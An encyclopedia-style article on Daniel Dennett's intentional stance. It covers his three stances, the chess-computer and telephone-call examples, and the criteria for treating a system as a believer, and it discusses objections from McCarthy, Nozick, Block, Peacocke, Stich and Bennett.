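# Dennett's intentional stance and when a system cannot usefully be treated as a rational agent

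## The three ways of predicting a system

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The predictor works out what the thing ought to believe and want, and expects it to act accordingly. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the method and built a theory of mind on it. On that theory, to have beliefs and desires is simply to be something whose behaviour the method predicts well. People use the method on one another all day without noticing, and also use it on dogs, chess programs and governments, with mixed success. Much of the argument about Dennett's theory concerns how orderly a thing's behaviour has to be before the method is useful.

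The idea first appears in Dennett's "Intentional Systems" (1971), and "True Believers" (1981) gives the fullest account of how to apply it. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) collects that essay and others from the same years. "Real Patterns" (1991) discusses in what sense beliefs and desires are real if people find them this way.

### Intentionality

"Intentional" here refers to intentionality, the philosophical term for aboutness. The name misleads most newcomers because it has little to do with doing something on purpose. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) explain in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything. The word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* compares the mind to a bow with arrows for different targets. The philosopher and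 psychologist Franz Brentano revived the medieval term in 1874 and held that all mental phenomena have intentionality and that nothing physical does.

Intending is only one of the mental states that are about something. An intention to buy milk is about milk, but so are the belief that the milk is sour and the hope that some remains. Someone can have either of these without intending to do anything.

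Two odd features of aboutness matter for prediction. First, a belief or desire can be about something that doesn't exist. People have believed in Poseidon, and anyone can want a two-ton diamond. Second, what someone believes or wants depends on how the object is described. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, a woman who sits next to Jones is sitting next to the Mad Strangler, whether or not she knows it. But she can hope that Jones will marry her sister without hoping that the Mad Strangler will. What people do therefore depends on how they take things to be, which can differ from how things are.

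Dennett illustrates this with a thought experiment aimed at behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner, who wanted to predict behaviour without mentioning beliefs. An experimenter trains a man to press the button under the longer of two pictures, then shows him the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of the lines distort their apparent length. If the training had tied his response to actual length, the illusion could not fool him, but everyone expects it to. The safe prediction is that he will press the button under the line he believes is longer.

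### The chess computer

Dennett's main example in 1971 is a person playing against a chess computer and trying to guess its next move. The person can do this in three ways, which Dennett calls stances.

From the physical stance, the player would apply the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, tracing the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine printed its reply. This would work in principle, but there are too many variables for anyone to calculate the result in practice. People use the physical stance for simpler predictions, such as that a branch will break when the snow comes. With machines, they mostly use it when something has gone wrong, as when a computer gives no answer because it isn't plugged in, since no other stance can predict a malfunction.

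A player taking the design stance ignores what the machine is made of and asks what its parts are for. Someone who knows the program can follow its instructions by hand and arrive at the same move. The parts can be routines that generate strategies, multipliers, or single transistors. *True Believers* gives the everyday example of an alarm clock. Almost anyone can tell when it will ring by looking at the dial, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The stance also works on living things, as when a gardener expects heavy pruning to produce denser foliage. These predictions assume that each part does its job, so they fail when a part breaks down. For a clock full of liquid helium, Dennett recommends going back to the physical stance.

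By 1971 the best chess programs had become too complicated for even their designers to predict in this way. The remaining option was to treat the machine rather like a human opponent and look for the best move available to it. This is the intentional stance, and whoever takes it toward a system is that system's interpreter. According to Dennett, the interpreter asks what the most rational thing for the computer to do is, given its goals, constraints and information, including any misinformation. The goals include checkmate, winning pieces and defence, each with some weight. The constraints are the rules and the starting position. The information covers the present position and may also cover the opponent, for instance that she cannot see four moves ahead or likes to trade knights and bishops.

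The interpreter assumes more than someone who reads the program. She assumes that the machine is working as its designers intended, and also that they designed it well enough to find the rational move. Her prediction can therefore fail because the machine breaks down or because its design is poor. A program that overvalues its queen will sometimes play a bad move even when every circuit works, and the interpreter could not have foreseen this from her reasoning.

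The interpreter may also fail to predict the machine's exact move because she does not know what information it has, because several moves are equally good, or because she is the weaker player. Every human now has this last problem, since chess programs long ago surpassed the best human players. A typical position allows a great many legal moves, but Dennett guesses that only about half a dozen have any merit, so an interpreter who cannot identify the exact move can still rule out most of the others.

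The three stances are compatible, so the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it. In 1971 Dennett treated the choice as a practical one and declined to argue about whether the computer really has beliefs. An interpreter may speak of beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" without changing the calculation.

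Dennett argues that we can't avoid attributing something like belief to the chess computer by saying that it merely stores information. A man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but reads no English also has a store of information, but it does nothing to guide him. The computer's information must affect which move it makes, and Dennett thinks that having information in this stronger sense is already very close to belief.

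### The intentional strategy, step by step

*True Believers* turns the chess player's reasoning into a general procedure:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same considerations.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

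The fourth step takes a little practical reasoning, and Dennett says only that this will yield a definite answer in many cases. Sometimes several acts are equally sensible given the beliefs and desires.

The "ought" in the second and third steps refers to the beliefs and desires that would suit a well-designed agent in that position, not to a moral duty. As an example of such a prediction, Dennett offers to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He allows for a few who mishear, are being difficult or make a slip of the tongue. The interpreter can make this prediction without a theory of mathematicians, by doing the sum and assuming that the mathematicians can do it too and want to get it right.

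Dennett's critic Stephen Stich (2011) notes in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* that predicting a system from the intentional stance calls for a complete theory of what an agent ought to believe and do. Dennett expected this theory to be closely related to decision theory, game theory and the logic of belief. It does not yet exist, so interpreters rely on common sense and some rough rules.

The working rule for beliefs is to credit the system with all the truths that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. People normally know about what they have been exposed to. If a man watched someone load a gun with the light on, hardly anyone will accept that he did not know it was loaded. The rule excludes irrelevant truths, even obvious ones. A person in a crowded room could easily work out the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers, but normally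 has no reason to, and so has no belief about it. Dennett admits that the rule credits people with rather too much, since they forget even important things.

An interpreter following the rule would also attribute only true beliefs, but everyone has some false ones. Dennett answers that a false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. Suppose a man wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool. The interpreter has to explain that he seems to see a snake there, knows that he does, and knows that he is sitting in a bar within a yard of the stool. Or suppose someone believes a falsehood because Jones told him so. He is right that Jones said it, that Jones is clever and that Jones did not mean to deceive him. The error must have a source, such as an illusion, a lapse of memory or a lie, but it also depends on true beliefs. Without such an explanation,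 the interpreter has no grounds for attributing one falsehood rather than any of the countless others the person might have believed.

It follows that believers mostly believe truths. Dennett guesses that the simple rule accounts for more than nine-tenths of anyone's beliefs, though he doubts that anybody could count them. The guess is more plausible when mundane beliefs are included. In Dennett's example, even if the ancient Greek philosopher Democritus was wrong about all of physics, he would still have been right about which house he lived in, what to look for in a pair of sandals, and millions of passing things that he saw and heard. Learned and unusual beliefs, true or false, do not come directly from exposure, so the interpreter has to trace how the believer reached them, by mostly good reasoning, from beliefs already attributed.

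The interpreter attributes desires by a similar rule, starting with the basic ones: survival, freedom from pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. These need no further explanation, as nobody has to say why they want to avoid pain. She then adds desires for whatever the agent believes is good for it and whatever it believes is the best means to its other ends. The second and third steps therefore depend on each other. Strange or self-destructive desires need a special explanation, just as false beliefs do.

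Without speech, no creature could show that it wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, and Dennett doubts that it could even form such a specific desire. Putting a desire into words also makes it more precise. A diner may have been merely hungry, but once she has ordered the omelette, she has an interest in getting exactly that. Dennett thinks the same thing happens with beliefs, but he warns against concluding from this that beliefs and desires are like sentences stored in the head.

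The interpreter first assumes that the agent draws every conclusion that follows from its beliefs, then lowers her estimate of its rationality as the evidence requires.

### A telephone call

Dennett illustrates these steps with an everyday example in *True Believers*. The telephone rings in Mrs Gardner's kitchen. From her side of the conversation, a listener gathers that the caller is someone dear to her who is coming home early, within the hour, and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. The listener predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag.

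Dennett gives the call and the prediction but leaves out the reasoning in between, which must go roughly like this. The listener assumes, almost without noticing, that the caller is rational. The caller has just heard Mrs Gardner ask for wine, and so believes that she wants some. The caller lives in the house and knows the way there, and like any adult in the town knows what sort of shop sells wine and that the shop will expect payment. The listener has no special evidence for most of this, but anyone in the caller's position ought to know it.

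The listener next works out the caller's desires. The caller wants to arrive alive, which comes from the basic list, and presumably wants the dinner to go well and the boss to leave in a good mood. Wine would help with that, so the caller wants wine. A rational person with these beliefs and desires would drive to a shop, buy a bottle and then drive home with the boss. The listener predicts this without knowing anything about the route, the traffic or the engine. His prediction leaves open which shop the caller will choose and whether the wine will be red or white.

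Dennett calls the prediction a bit risky but a good bet. It could fail through breakdown, if the caller fainted at the wheel, or through an ordinary weakness of human design, if the caller meant to stop at the shop but forgot. The listener might also have assigned the wrong beliefs and desires, because the caller had invented the story about the boss. If the car arrived without a bottle, few people would conclude that the caller was irrational. As Dennett observed in 1971, they look first for something the person did not know, or for a goal that mattered more than they had supposed. Perhaps the line was bad, or the caller was running late and cared more about punctuality than wine.

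### What makes something an intentional system

In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. In *True Believers* (1981) he required that this strategy predict the system's behaviour "reliably and voluminously". The earlier paper left aside whether such systems really have beliefs, but *True Believers* holds that anything that meets the new definition is a believer in the fullest sense. Dennett adds that anyone is free to take the intentional stance toward anything, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

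Neither definition refers to what is inside the system. Stich illustrates this with Dennett's story of a woman called Mary and two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes model Mary's as closely as anyone likes. Sally reaches the same results by a quite different method of computation, and her delays and slips may not match Mary's. All three behave alike at the level of ordinary actions, so the beliefs and desires that predict Mary's actions predict the robots' equally well. By Dennett's definition, if Mary is an intentional system, then so are Ruth and Sally.

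The demand for ample prediction is important because the intentional strategy is so easy to apply. Anyone can say that a lectern wants to stay where it is, or that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, and correctly predict what it will do next.

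## When the intentional stance is worth adopting

Such easy successes prove little, so Dennett needs a condition that includes the chess computer and excludes the lectern. He offered one in 1971 as practical advice about when the stance is likely to be useful, and another in 1981 to settle what it takes to be a believer.

### Good design and no easier method

In 1971 Dennett expected the intentional stance to be useful when an interpreter has reason to think a system is well designed and doubts that she could predict its behavior in practice from the design or physical stance. The chess computer meets both conditions because it is well designed and too complicated to follow.

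Natural selection can produce good design without a designer. Dennett imagines explorers on a distant planet who find things that move about, multiply and decay but are otherwise quite unlike anything on Earth. If the explorers have reason to think that natural selection has been at work there, they can assume that the creatures mostly respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. They can then work out what would harm or help a creature with that sort of body, which goals would suit it and which information would be useful to it. The creatures don't have to eat, sleep or listen, or share any human hopes or foibles, for this to work.

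The explorers' reasoning is circular, because they can infer a belief from an act only if they already assume a desire, and a desire only if they already assume a belief. Dennett accepts this circularity. The creatures' needs, the regularities in their behaviour and the assumption of good design independently limit which beliefs and desires the explorers can attribute to them.

Dennett's examples from 1981 include the clam, a simpler product of natural selection. He says that a clam that believes there is danger will keep its shell closed until something convinces it that the danger has passed. Someone walking on a beach who knows nothing about a clam's nerves and muscles has no better way to predict what it will do. But a biologist who knew which stimuli close the shell, and for how long, could predict its behavior from the design stance. The thermostat raises the same difficulty, because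 it is well designed for its job but any heating engineer fully understands how it works. So on the 1971 condition, whether the stance is worth adopting may depend on what a person knows about the system.

Lightning fails the condition of good design, since neither an engineer nor natural selection designed it. Yet an electrician once explained to Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking second-best paths, so protecting an underground water pump means making a better path more obvious to the lightning. Dennett counts this as a case in which the strategy works, so the intentional stance can be a little useful even for a system that was not designed. Good design is better understood as a reason to expect the stance to work before trying it than as a requirement.

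In 1971, Dennett said that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. On that view, the stance can be worth adopting for one person and not for another. A chess player deciding how to avoid defeat doesn't need to know whether everyone else would choose the same stance. This variation became a problem once Dennett claimed that intentional systems really are believers, because it would be odd if a clam had beliefs for a walker but none for a biologist.

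### Reliable and ample prediction

The 1981 condition is that the stance should predict a system's behaviour reliably and voluminously, and it doesn't mention design or other methods. Even a lectern's behaviour can be predicted reliably this way. While giving a lecture, Dennett supposed that the lectern in front of him believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern did.

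Dennett objects that the interpreter already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. If two porters had carried it out of the room, she could just as easily have said that it wanted to leave. An explanation that someone can adjust to fit any outcome gains no support from fitting the actual one. The listener in Mrs Gardner's kitchen instead started from the caller's situation and worked out what the caller ought to believe and want. This led him to a new prediction about a bottle of wine, and the prediction could have been wrong.

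Astrology has the same fault as the story about the lectern. Dennett points out that astrologers' predictions come true either by luck or because they are so vague that almost any event would confirm them. No one is known to have a life that astrology can predict, but Dennett adds that such people would be "astrological systems", and it would be worth asking why the method worked on them.

The other half of the condition, ample prediction, excludes the lectern even if the interpreter didn't already know that furniture stays where it is. The philosopher Mark Richard argued that Dennett had no principled way to deny beliefs to lecterns. Dennett (1994) replied in *Get Real* that no single success counts for much. He is impressed that an interpreter can make any number of different predictions about a person on the spot and find the vast majority of them correct. She generates these predictions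 as she needs them by asking what would be rational, not by recalling thousands of memorised laws of behaviour, which nobody could have taught her. When she asks the same question about the lectern, she always gets the same prediction, that it will stay where it is.

Treating lightning as an agent is slightly more useful. From the electrician's way of talking, we can correctly predict that lightning will head for the ground and that a good conductor will divert it. But we can't predict anything further, such as whether lightning will be harder to trick next time, and anyone who tried would go wrong. The thermostat is reliable but can do only one or two things. The clam has a few more responses to a few more circumstances.

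Dennett does not say how many predictions are enough. He observes that the strategy works at least a little even in the most dubious cases, and he thinks that sorting the real believers from the merely convenient cases would never end unless someone settled it by decree. "Reliably and voluminously" therefore describes a scale, with the lectern at or near zero and people very high on it.

A prediction can be useful without being exact. A chess player who expects an opponent to choose one of half a dozen sensible moves can rule out most of the legal ones, and can do so again after every move.

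People are predictable in the same way. An interpreter using the intentional stance cannot foresee a stock trader's exact purchases or a politician's exact words in a speech, but may be very confident that the trader won't buy utilities today, or that the politician will side with the unions against his party. Such predictions leave out how the person will carry out the action, and Dennett thinks this is a strength because it lets an interpreter build one prediction on another. He imagines the US Secretary of State announcing that he is a paid agent of the KGB. The President would confer with the Cabinet and relieve the Secretary of his duties pending investigations. A news conference would follow, then newspaper stories, editorials about the stories, and letters about the editorials. None of these predictions is daring, but Dennett doubts that any practical extension of physics or biology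 could be used to predict this sequence under any description.

### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

The trouble with the clam and the thermostat came from confusing whether it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a thing with whether it is legitimate. The computer scientist John McCarthy separated the two questions in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate, he argued, when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

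McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, but hardly ever necessary. The three beliefs he allows it are that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK. Its one goal is that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about the weather or the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on. It also doesn't understand the concept of "too cold", since the structure of that phrase belongs to the language of the person describing it. McCarthy still finds a modest benefit in ascribing these beliefs, because the same three describe all thermostats, even though they measure temperature by various mechanisms.

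McCarthy also ascribed beliefs to thermostats when his own house was too hot upstairs. He reasoned that either the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was. The plumber found that a stuck valve was keeping the controller from turning off the hot water, and that neither thermostat was mistaken. Thinking about false beliefs gave McCarthy two places to look, but only the physical stance could describe the actual fault.

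Ascribing beliefs is most useful when people know little about a system's structure, but McCarthy argues that it can help even someone who has a program's complete listing. That person usually can't observe the program's current state. A simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly, and no finite number of simulations would establish a general truth about what the program does. McCarthy's example is an operating system that shares one computer among many users and refuses to run somebody's program. A technician might guess that the system believes the user doesn't want to run it, or that he has used up his quota. The technician can often test such guesses while knowing surprisingly little about how the system works inside.

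McCarthy's criteria also give a better reason than the interpreter's prior knowledge for denying that the lectern has beliefs. He prefers to ascribe the fewest beliefs that still account for what a system does, so he ascribes none to a stone that neither changes nor acts. The same reasoning rules out the lectern's belief about the civilised world, because we can predict the lectern equally well without it. Leaving out the thermostat's three beliefs makes its behaviour harder to predict, unless a description of the mechanism replaces them.

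In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), notes on an early version of Dennett's essay, McCarthy complained that Dennett expected too complete a set of beliefs and goals before he would call anything intentional. McCarthy compared this to starting the number system at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers are worth having. In this analogy, the thermostat is the 1, or perhaps the 2. It looks silly considered alone, but a theory that left it out would be harder to state. Computer scientists have since proposed formal definitions of an agent, and have had to decide how to treat such minimal cases.

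### Nozick's Martians

Usefulness in McCarthy's sense plainly depends on the user. The American philosopher Robert Nozick put to Dennett an objection that threatens to make belief itself depend on the user too. Set out step by step, it runs as follows:

1. People count as believers because the intentional stance predicts what they do when no other method can.
2. There could be beings, say from Mars, who were so intelligent that they could predict everything people do from physics alone. People would be to them what a simple thermostat is to a clever engineer.
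3. These Martians would gain no predictions by attributing beliefs to people.
4. From the Martians' point of view, therefore, people would not be believers.
5. Whether people are believers is therefore not an objective matter. They are believers only to observers who share their intellectual limits.

Dennett grants that the Martians could predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance by treating Wall Street as a swarm of particles. But he denies that this would make people's beliefs depend on who is observing them, because the Martians would be overlooking something that is there.

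Dennett asks what Martians would see when a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would predict exactly how the broker's fingers move as he dials and how his vocal cords vibrate as he speaks. But he could have dialled with a different finger or used different words, or a different broker could have placed the order, and the market would have gone on in the same way. Dennett compares this to a spark plug. Many kinds of device can fit the same socket and do the same work, and someone who doesn't realise this has not understood the engine. Similarly, the possible phone calls are all ways of ordering 500 shares of General Motors, and Martians who followed only the actual movements would miss this.

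A defender of Nozick can reply that the Martians could discover this as well, by calculating what would have happened if the broker had moved differently. They could then list every physical event that has the same effect on the market. Dennett grants in *Get Real* that such a list must exist, though it would be unimaginably long, and that its predictions would be as good as those we make by talking of beliefs. He points out that someone could also list the physical arrangements that make an animal a herbivore, and nobody concludes that herbivores are unreal. The Martians would notice that the items on their list always had the same result, but without the idea of an order for shares they could not explain why. This is a good answer, but it shifts from Dennett's original claim, that the Martians would miss a pattern that supports predictions, to what the pattern explains.

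Dennett also imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human both hear Mrs Gardner's side of the telephone call, and both predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. The Martian has to calculate a great deal, including that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away and so avoid another car, whose course he has also had to calculate. The human knows none of this and still gets the right answer. This would look like magic to a Martian who had never thought of people as having beliefs, because he couldn't explain how the human knew that the person who got out at the shop would get back in.

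A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford pointed out that the Martian need not be surprised, since he could include the human in his calculations and predict the human's prediction. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that the prediction was true, even though the human had no contact with most of the events the Martian had to take into account.

Dennett noticed a further flaw in the story. The Martian is competing with the human, and so must already regard him as a being who believes his own prediction and wants to win. Dennett uses this to support his view. He argues that beings that observe, predict and communicate have to regard themselves as intentional systems, and that anyone who hopes to learn what others know has to regard them in the same way. The Martians therefore can't lack the concepts of belief and desire, even if they fail to apply them to people.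 But a way of thinking can be indispensable without being true, so Dennett's case for the objectivity of belief rests mainly on the stockbroker example.

McCarthy's paper challenges the second step, although he was not discussing Nozick. He imagines robots that live inside Life, a mathematical world made of a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. The robots know the rule and their world's initial state, which is all the physics there is, but they still can't predict what the others will do. Any simulation they run is slower than the world itself, and no method could predict every configuration in advance, because someone could build a robot that used the method to predict its own next act and then did something else. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a successful robot would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to the other robots. Martians who traded and talked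 with people would be in much the same position. Nozick's objection still stands, however, because it requires only Martians who watch from a distance and don't interfere.

### What depends on the interpreter

Dennett distinguishes the free choice of a stance from its objective success. The interpreter decides whether to treat something as a rational agent, what to predict about it and how much detail she needs. How much she gains also depends on her, since an engineer learns nothing from attributing beliefs to a thermostat, while someone with no mechanical aptitude finds it useful. But her predictions would have come true just as often if someone else had made them, and even if nobody had, it would still be a fact that they would have succeeded.

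This division causes some trouble for Dennett's treatment of the lectern. He excludes it because the story about its beliefs gives people no predictive power they did not already have, but that depends as much on the people as on the lectern. If this were the test of belief, Nozick's objection would succeed, since the intentional stance gives his Martians no new predictive power over human beings either. Dennett can answer the objection only if being a believer depends on how rich a pattern there is to find, whether or not a particular observer can get the same predictions another way. The lectern still fails on this reading, because it does only one thing. The thermostat passes to a very small degree, for the engineer as well as for everyone else. An interpreter can then decide whether to use the stance by comparing it with other methods, and this comparison is roughly what McCarthy means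 by usefulness. Dennett later says more in "Real Patterns" about what makes a pattern real, in terms of how much it shortens a description of the data.

### Is success enough?

Other critics accept that the pattern is objective but deny that it is sufficient for having beliefs. They argue that two systems might behave exactly alike even though only one has beliefs, because different processes might produce the behaviour.

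The best-known example comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block was attacking a view about intelligence that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. On the version of this view that he considers, a system has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

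Block's machine has this capacity for an hour at a time. Its programmers list every hour-long typed conversation in which one side's contributions are all sensible. To keep the replies convincing, they might use the ones Block's Aunt Bertha would give. The list is enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the judge answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

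An interpreter could predict the sense of the machine's replies very well by asking what Aunt Bertha believes and wants. But Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation and put it on the machine's list of replies.

Block compares the machine with a two-way radio, which also gives sensible replies if there is a sensible person at the other end. But that person has to hear the questions, so nobody would say the radio itself has the capacity to answer them. The programmers in Block's example finished their work before the conversation began and never hear the judge, so the machine does all the responding. This is why he thinks the machine satisfies the definition and refutes it.

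Block claims only that at least one way of producing intelligent-seeming behaviour doesn't count as intelligence. He would call Martians intelligent if they behaved just as people do but processed information very differently, and he would accuse anyone who disagreed of chauvinism. Ruth and Sally, the two robots that match Mary's actions by different methods, could therefore both be intelligent by his standards, provided that neither works by looking up answers in a list.

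Block also estimates how large the list would be. There are perhaps 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He arbitrarily supposes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences. That gives (10<sup>15</sup>)<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>1500</sup>, possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block argues that the size doesn't matter, because the definition is a claim about what intelligence is, and a machine that is merely logically possible can refute such a claim.

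In *Sense and Content* (1983), the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a related case in which a computer on Mars controls a whole human body by radio. The computer contains a vast but finite set of instructions specifying what a typical person with a given history would do in response to any stimulation, so the body always behaves as a person would. An interpreter would predict its behavior as successfully as anyone else's, but Peacocke denies that it has any beliefs or desires.

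Dennett's definitions leave out what is inside a system. He welcomes this because it means that no discovery about the brain could show that people have no beliefs. Stich uses another Martian example to object that a puppet would also count as having beliefs if Martians controlled it skilfully enough from a distance.

### Enriching the thermostat

Dennett still maintains that a believer is just a system that can be reliably predicted from the intentional stance. But he answers that this apparently superficial test severely limits what a believer can be like inside, because a system can't be richly predictable without the right sort of insides. He defends this claim by imagining a thermostat improved one step at a time.

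Dennett begins by granting the simple thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold and that the boiler is off. He then removes most of their content, because nothing in the control mechanism is specific to heat. With different attachments, it could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. We should say at most that the thermostat can believe that some A is too F or too G, and that if it wants A to be more F, it should do K. If its state is about a particular boiler, that is only because somebody connected it to that boiler.

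Next, Dennett gives the device more ways to learn about temperature. He adds an eye that can recognise people huddled together and shivering, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. He also gives it enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. Then he expands its tasks to include choosing the fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping.

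These additions require a much more complicated interior. A general-purpose eye needs far more machinery than a detector for shivering, and each belief-like state has to take part in more inferences, sometimes as a premise and sometimes as a conclusion. The device also becomes harder to use for anything else, such as regulating the speed of a train. If someone moved it to new surroundings, it would detect the change and adjust its internal state to suit them. Eventually, for practical purposes, its states can be interpreted in only one way, and Dennett is willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. He finds no point in the series at which real representation begins, so the difference between a thermostat and a person is one of degree, though an immense one.

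Dennett's argument depends on the observation that when designers increase what a system can handle by, say, ten per cent, its internal complexity tends to grow by orders of magnitude. A brain is small and fast yet can handle an almost unlimited range of new situations, so it must use some very efficient principles of representation, though he does not claim to know what they are. Many cognitive scientists suppose that the brain contains a sentence-like structure for each belief. Dennett thinks some loose version of this will probably prove correct, but he insists that it is a further hypothesis. In 1971 he had said that a successful intentional prediction neither confirms nor disconfirms any particular picture of a system's design. That is compatible with his argument about the brain, because extensive predictive success can rule out a head full of sawdust, his example in *Get Real*, without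 showing which of the remaining designs is right.

This engineering argument rules out Block's machine in practice. Nobody could store 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, so anything that converses like Aunt Bertha must be doing it some other way. But Block needed the machine to be only logically possible, and the enriched thermostat doesn't rule that out. In *Get Real*, Dennett says this doesn't trouble him. If physicists found something with the internal structure of a magnet that didn't attract iron, he says, they would have more urgent worries than what to call it. Likewise, if he met a plausible believer with no suitable structure inside, his whole theory of mind would be wrong, which would matter more than what word to use.

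Dennett also disputes that looking up an answer is a sign of stupidity. A navigator at sea can find his position in a book of tables because somebody had the intelligence to do the hard mathematics in advance. If Oscar Wilde had lain awake every night composing and memorising witty replies for later use, they would still have been his own jokes. Dennett concludes that Block's machine would also be the product of real intelligence, exercised earlier. Block agrees, but says the intelligence belongs to the programmers. The comparison with Wilde doesn't help, because Wilde would have both written the replies and delivered them. Dennett's defence therefore succeeds if he is describing the believers that actually exist, but Block's example still counts against him if "all there is" to being a believer means what it appears to mean.

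Peacocke's body also raises the problem of where the believer is. The enriched thermostat shows that something between the sensors and the movements must be complicated, but not that all of it must be inside one body. Suppose the computer on Mars worked out what to do reasonably efficiently instead of consulting a vast set of stored instructions. Dennett could then say that the body and the computer together make up a believer, and that the body alone is only a part of it. If the computer does use stored instructions, the difficulty is the same as Block's, and the computer's being on Mars makes no difference.

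The puppets are harder to deal with in this way, because the Martians who control them have complex internal processes but not the right beliefs. An interpreter can predict that a puppet will stop to buy wine by assuming that it wants some, but the Martian controlling it may have no interest in wine and want only to make the puppet seem human. The desire that gives the correct prediction is then not the Martian's, and if Stich's doubt is sound, it isn't the puppet's either.

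This difficulty also arises in realistic cases. Block describes a man, Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other. Jones plays the first grandmaster's moves against the second, and the second's replies against the first. Anyone who credited Jones with a deep understanding of the position would predict his moves very well. The mistake would become obvious as soon as one grandmaster left, because Jones would have nothing to copy. Dennett can fairly say that ample prediction includes predicting what happens in such cases, and that Jones fails the test. A puppet also fails it if the radio signal stops. Block's machine would pass, because its programmers finished their work before the conversation started.

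## Why a single act makes sense only within a larger pattern

Even when everyone agrees that a system has beliefs, an interpreter has to see a good deal of its behaviour to work out which ones. No single act shows what someone believes, because many combinations of beliefs and desires can lead to the same act.

### The man under the tree

In 1971, Dennett gave the example of a man standing under a tree. This is evidence that he believes it is raining only if he wants to stay dry. His standing there is also evidence that he wants to stay dry, but only if he believes the tree will shelter him. An observer could ask him whether he believes this, but a yes would be evidence only if he wants to tell the truth, and she would need evidence for that too.

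Because of this circle, simple attempts to define belief in terms of behaviour fail. A behaviourist might define believing it is raining as being disposed to take shelter, but would have to add "if one wants to stay dry", and wanting is another mental state. Dennett says this problem turned the philosopher W. V. Quine against talk of beliefs and frustrated the psychologist Edward Tolman, who had hoped to define mental terms by experimental procedures.

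Dennett thinks interpreters escape the circle by assuming that people generally have the beliefs and desires they ought to have in their circumstances. The observer can start by assuming that the man has noticed the rain, knows that trees give shelter and would rather be dry. She may be wrong on any of these points. But if such assumptions were usually wrong, nobody could use the concept of belief.

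Further acts help her to check. Suppose light rain is falling on a park and the man has been under an oak for several minutes. He steps away from a gap in the leaves where water is coming through. When the rain stops he walks off, although nobody has joined him and a neighbour he knows is still on the path. Here are four explanations of why he was standing there, and how each fares with what he did next:

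| He believes that | He wants to | Stepping away from the drip | Leaving when the rain stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is raining and the tree will shelter him | stay dry | expected | expected |
| it is raining and the drops under trees are bigger | get wet | counts against | possible |
| a friend will meet him there | see her | unexplained | counts against |
| the trunk hides him from his neighbour | avoid the neighbour | unexplained | counts against |

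Only the wish to stay dry explains both acts. An interpreter could still defend the explanation involving the friend by supposing that she cancelled just as the rain stopped. But then he must have learned that she had cancelled, perhaps by looking at his phone, and the interpreter can check whether he did. Each such defense attributes more beliefs to him, which should also affect his other acts.

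Dennett, borrowing from McCarthy, compares interpreting a person's behavior to deciphering a coded message. The longer the message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of deciphering it will both make sense. Similarly, two accounts of a man's beliefs may both fit what he does in a few minutes in a park, but they are much less likely to both fit everything he does in a year. Dennett allows that there could still be what philosophers call indeterminacy, where two interpretations do equally well and no further fact decides between them.

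### How behaviour has to hang together

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agrees with much of Dennett's theory but wants a stricter test for ascribing beliefs. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he argues that we should ascribe beliefs only when doing so unites episodes that otherwise have little in common. He imagines a creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A single link between stimulus and movement explains everything it does, so ascribing a belief about food would add nothing.

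Some animals get food by many different movements, in response to many different sights and smells. The situations in which they make these movements share only the fact that the animal can get food in them. Bennett also includes situations that only seem to the animal to be like this, to allow for mistakes. The idea of getting food now adds something to the explanation, because no description of the stimuli alone would pick out the same cases.

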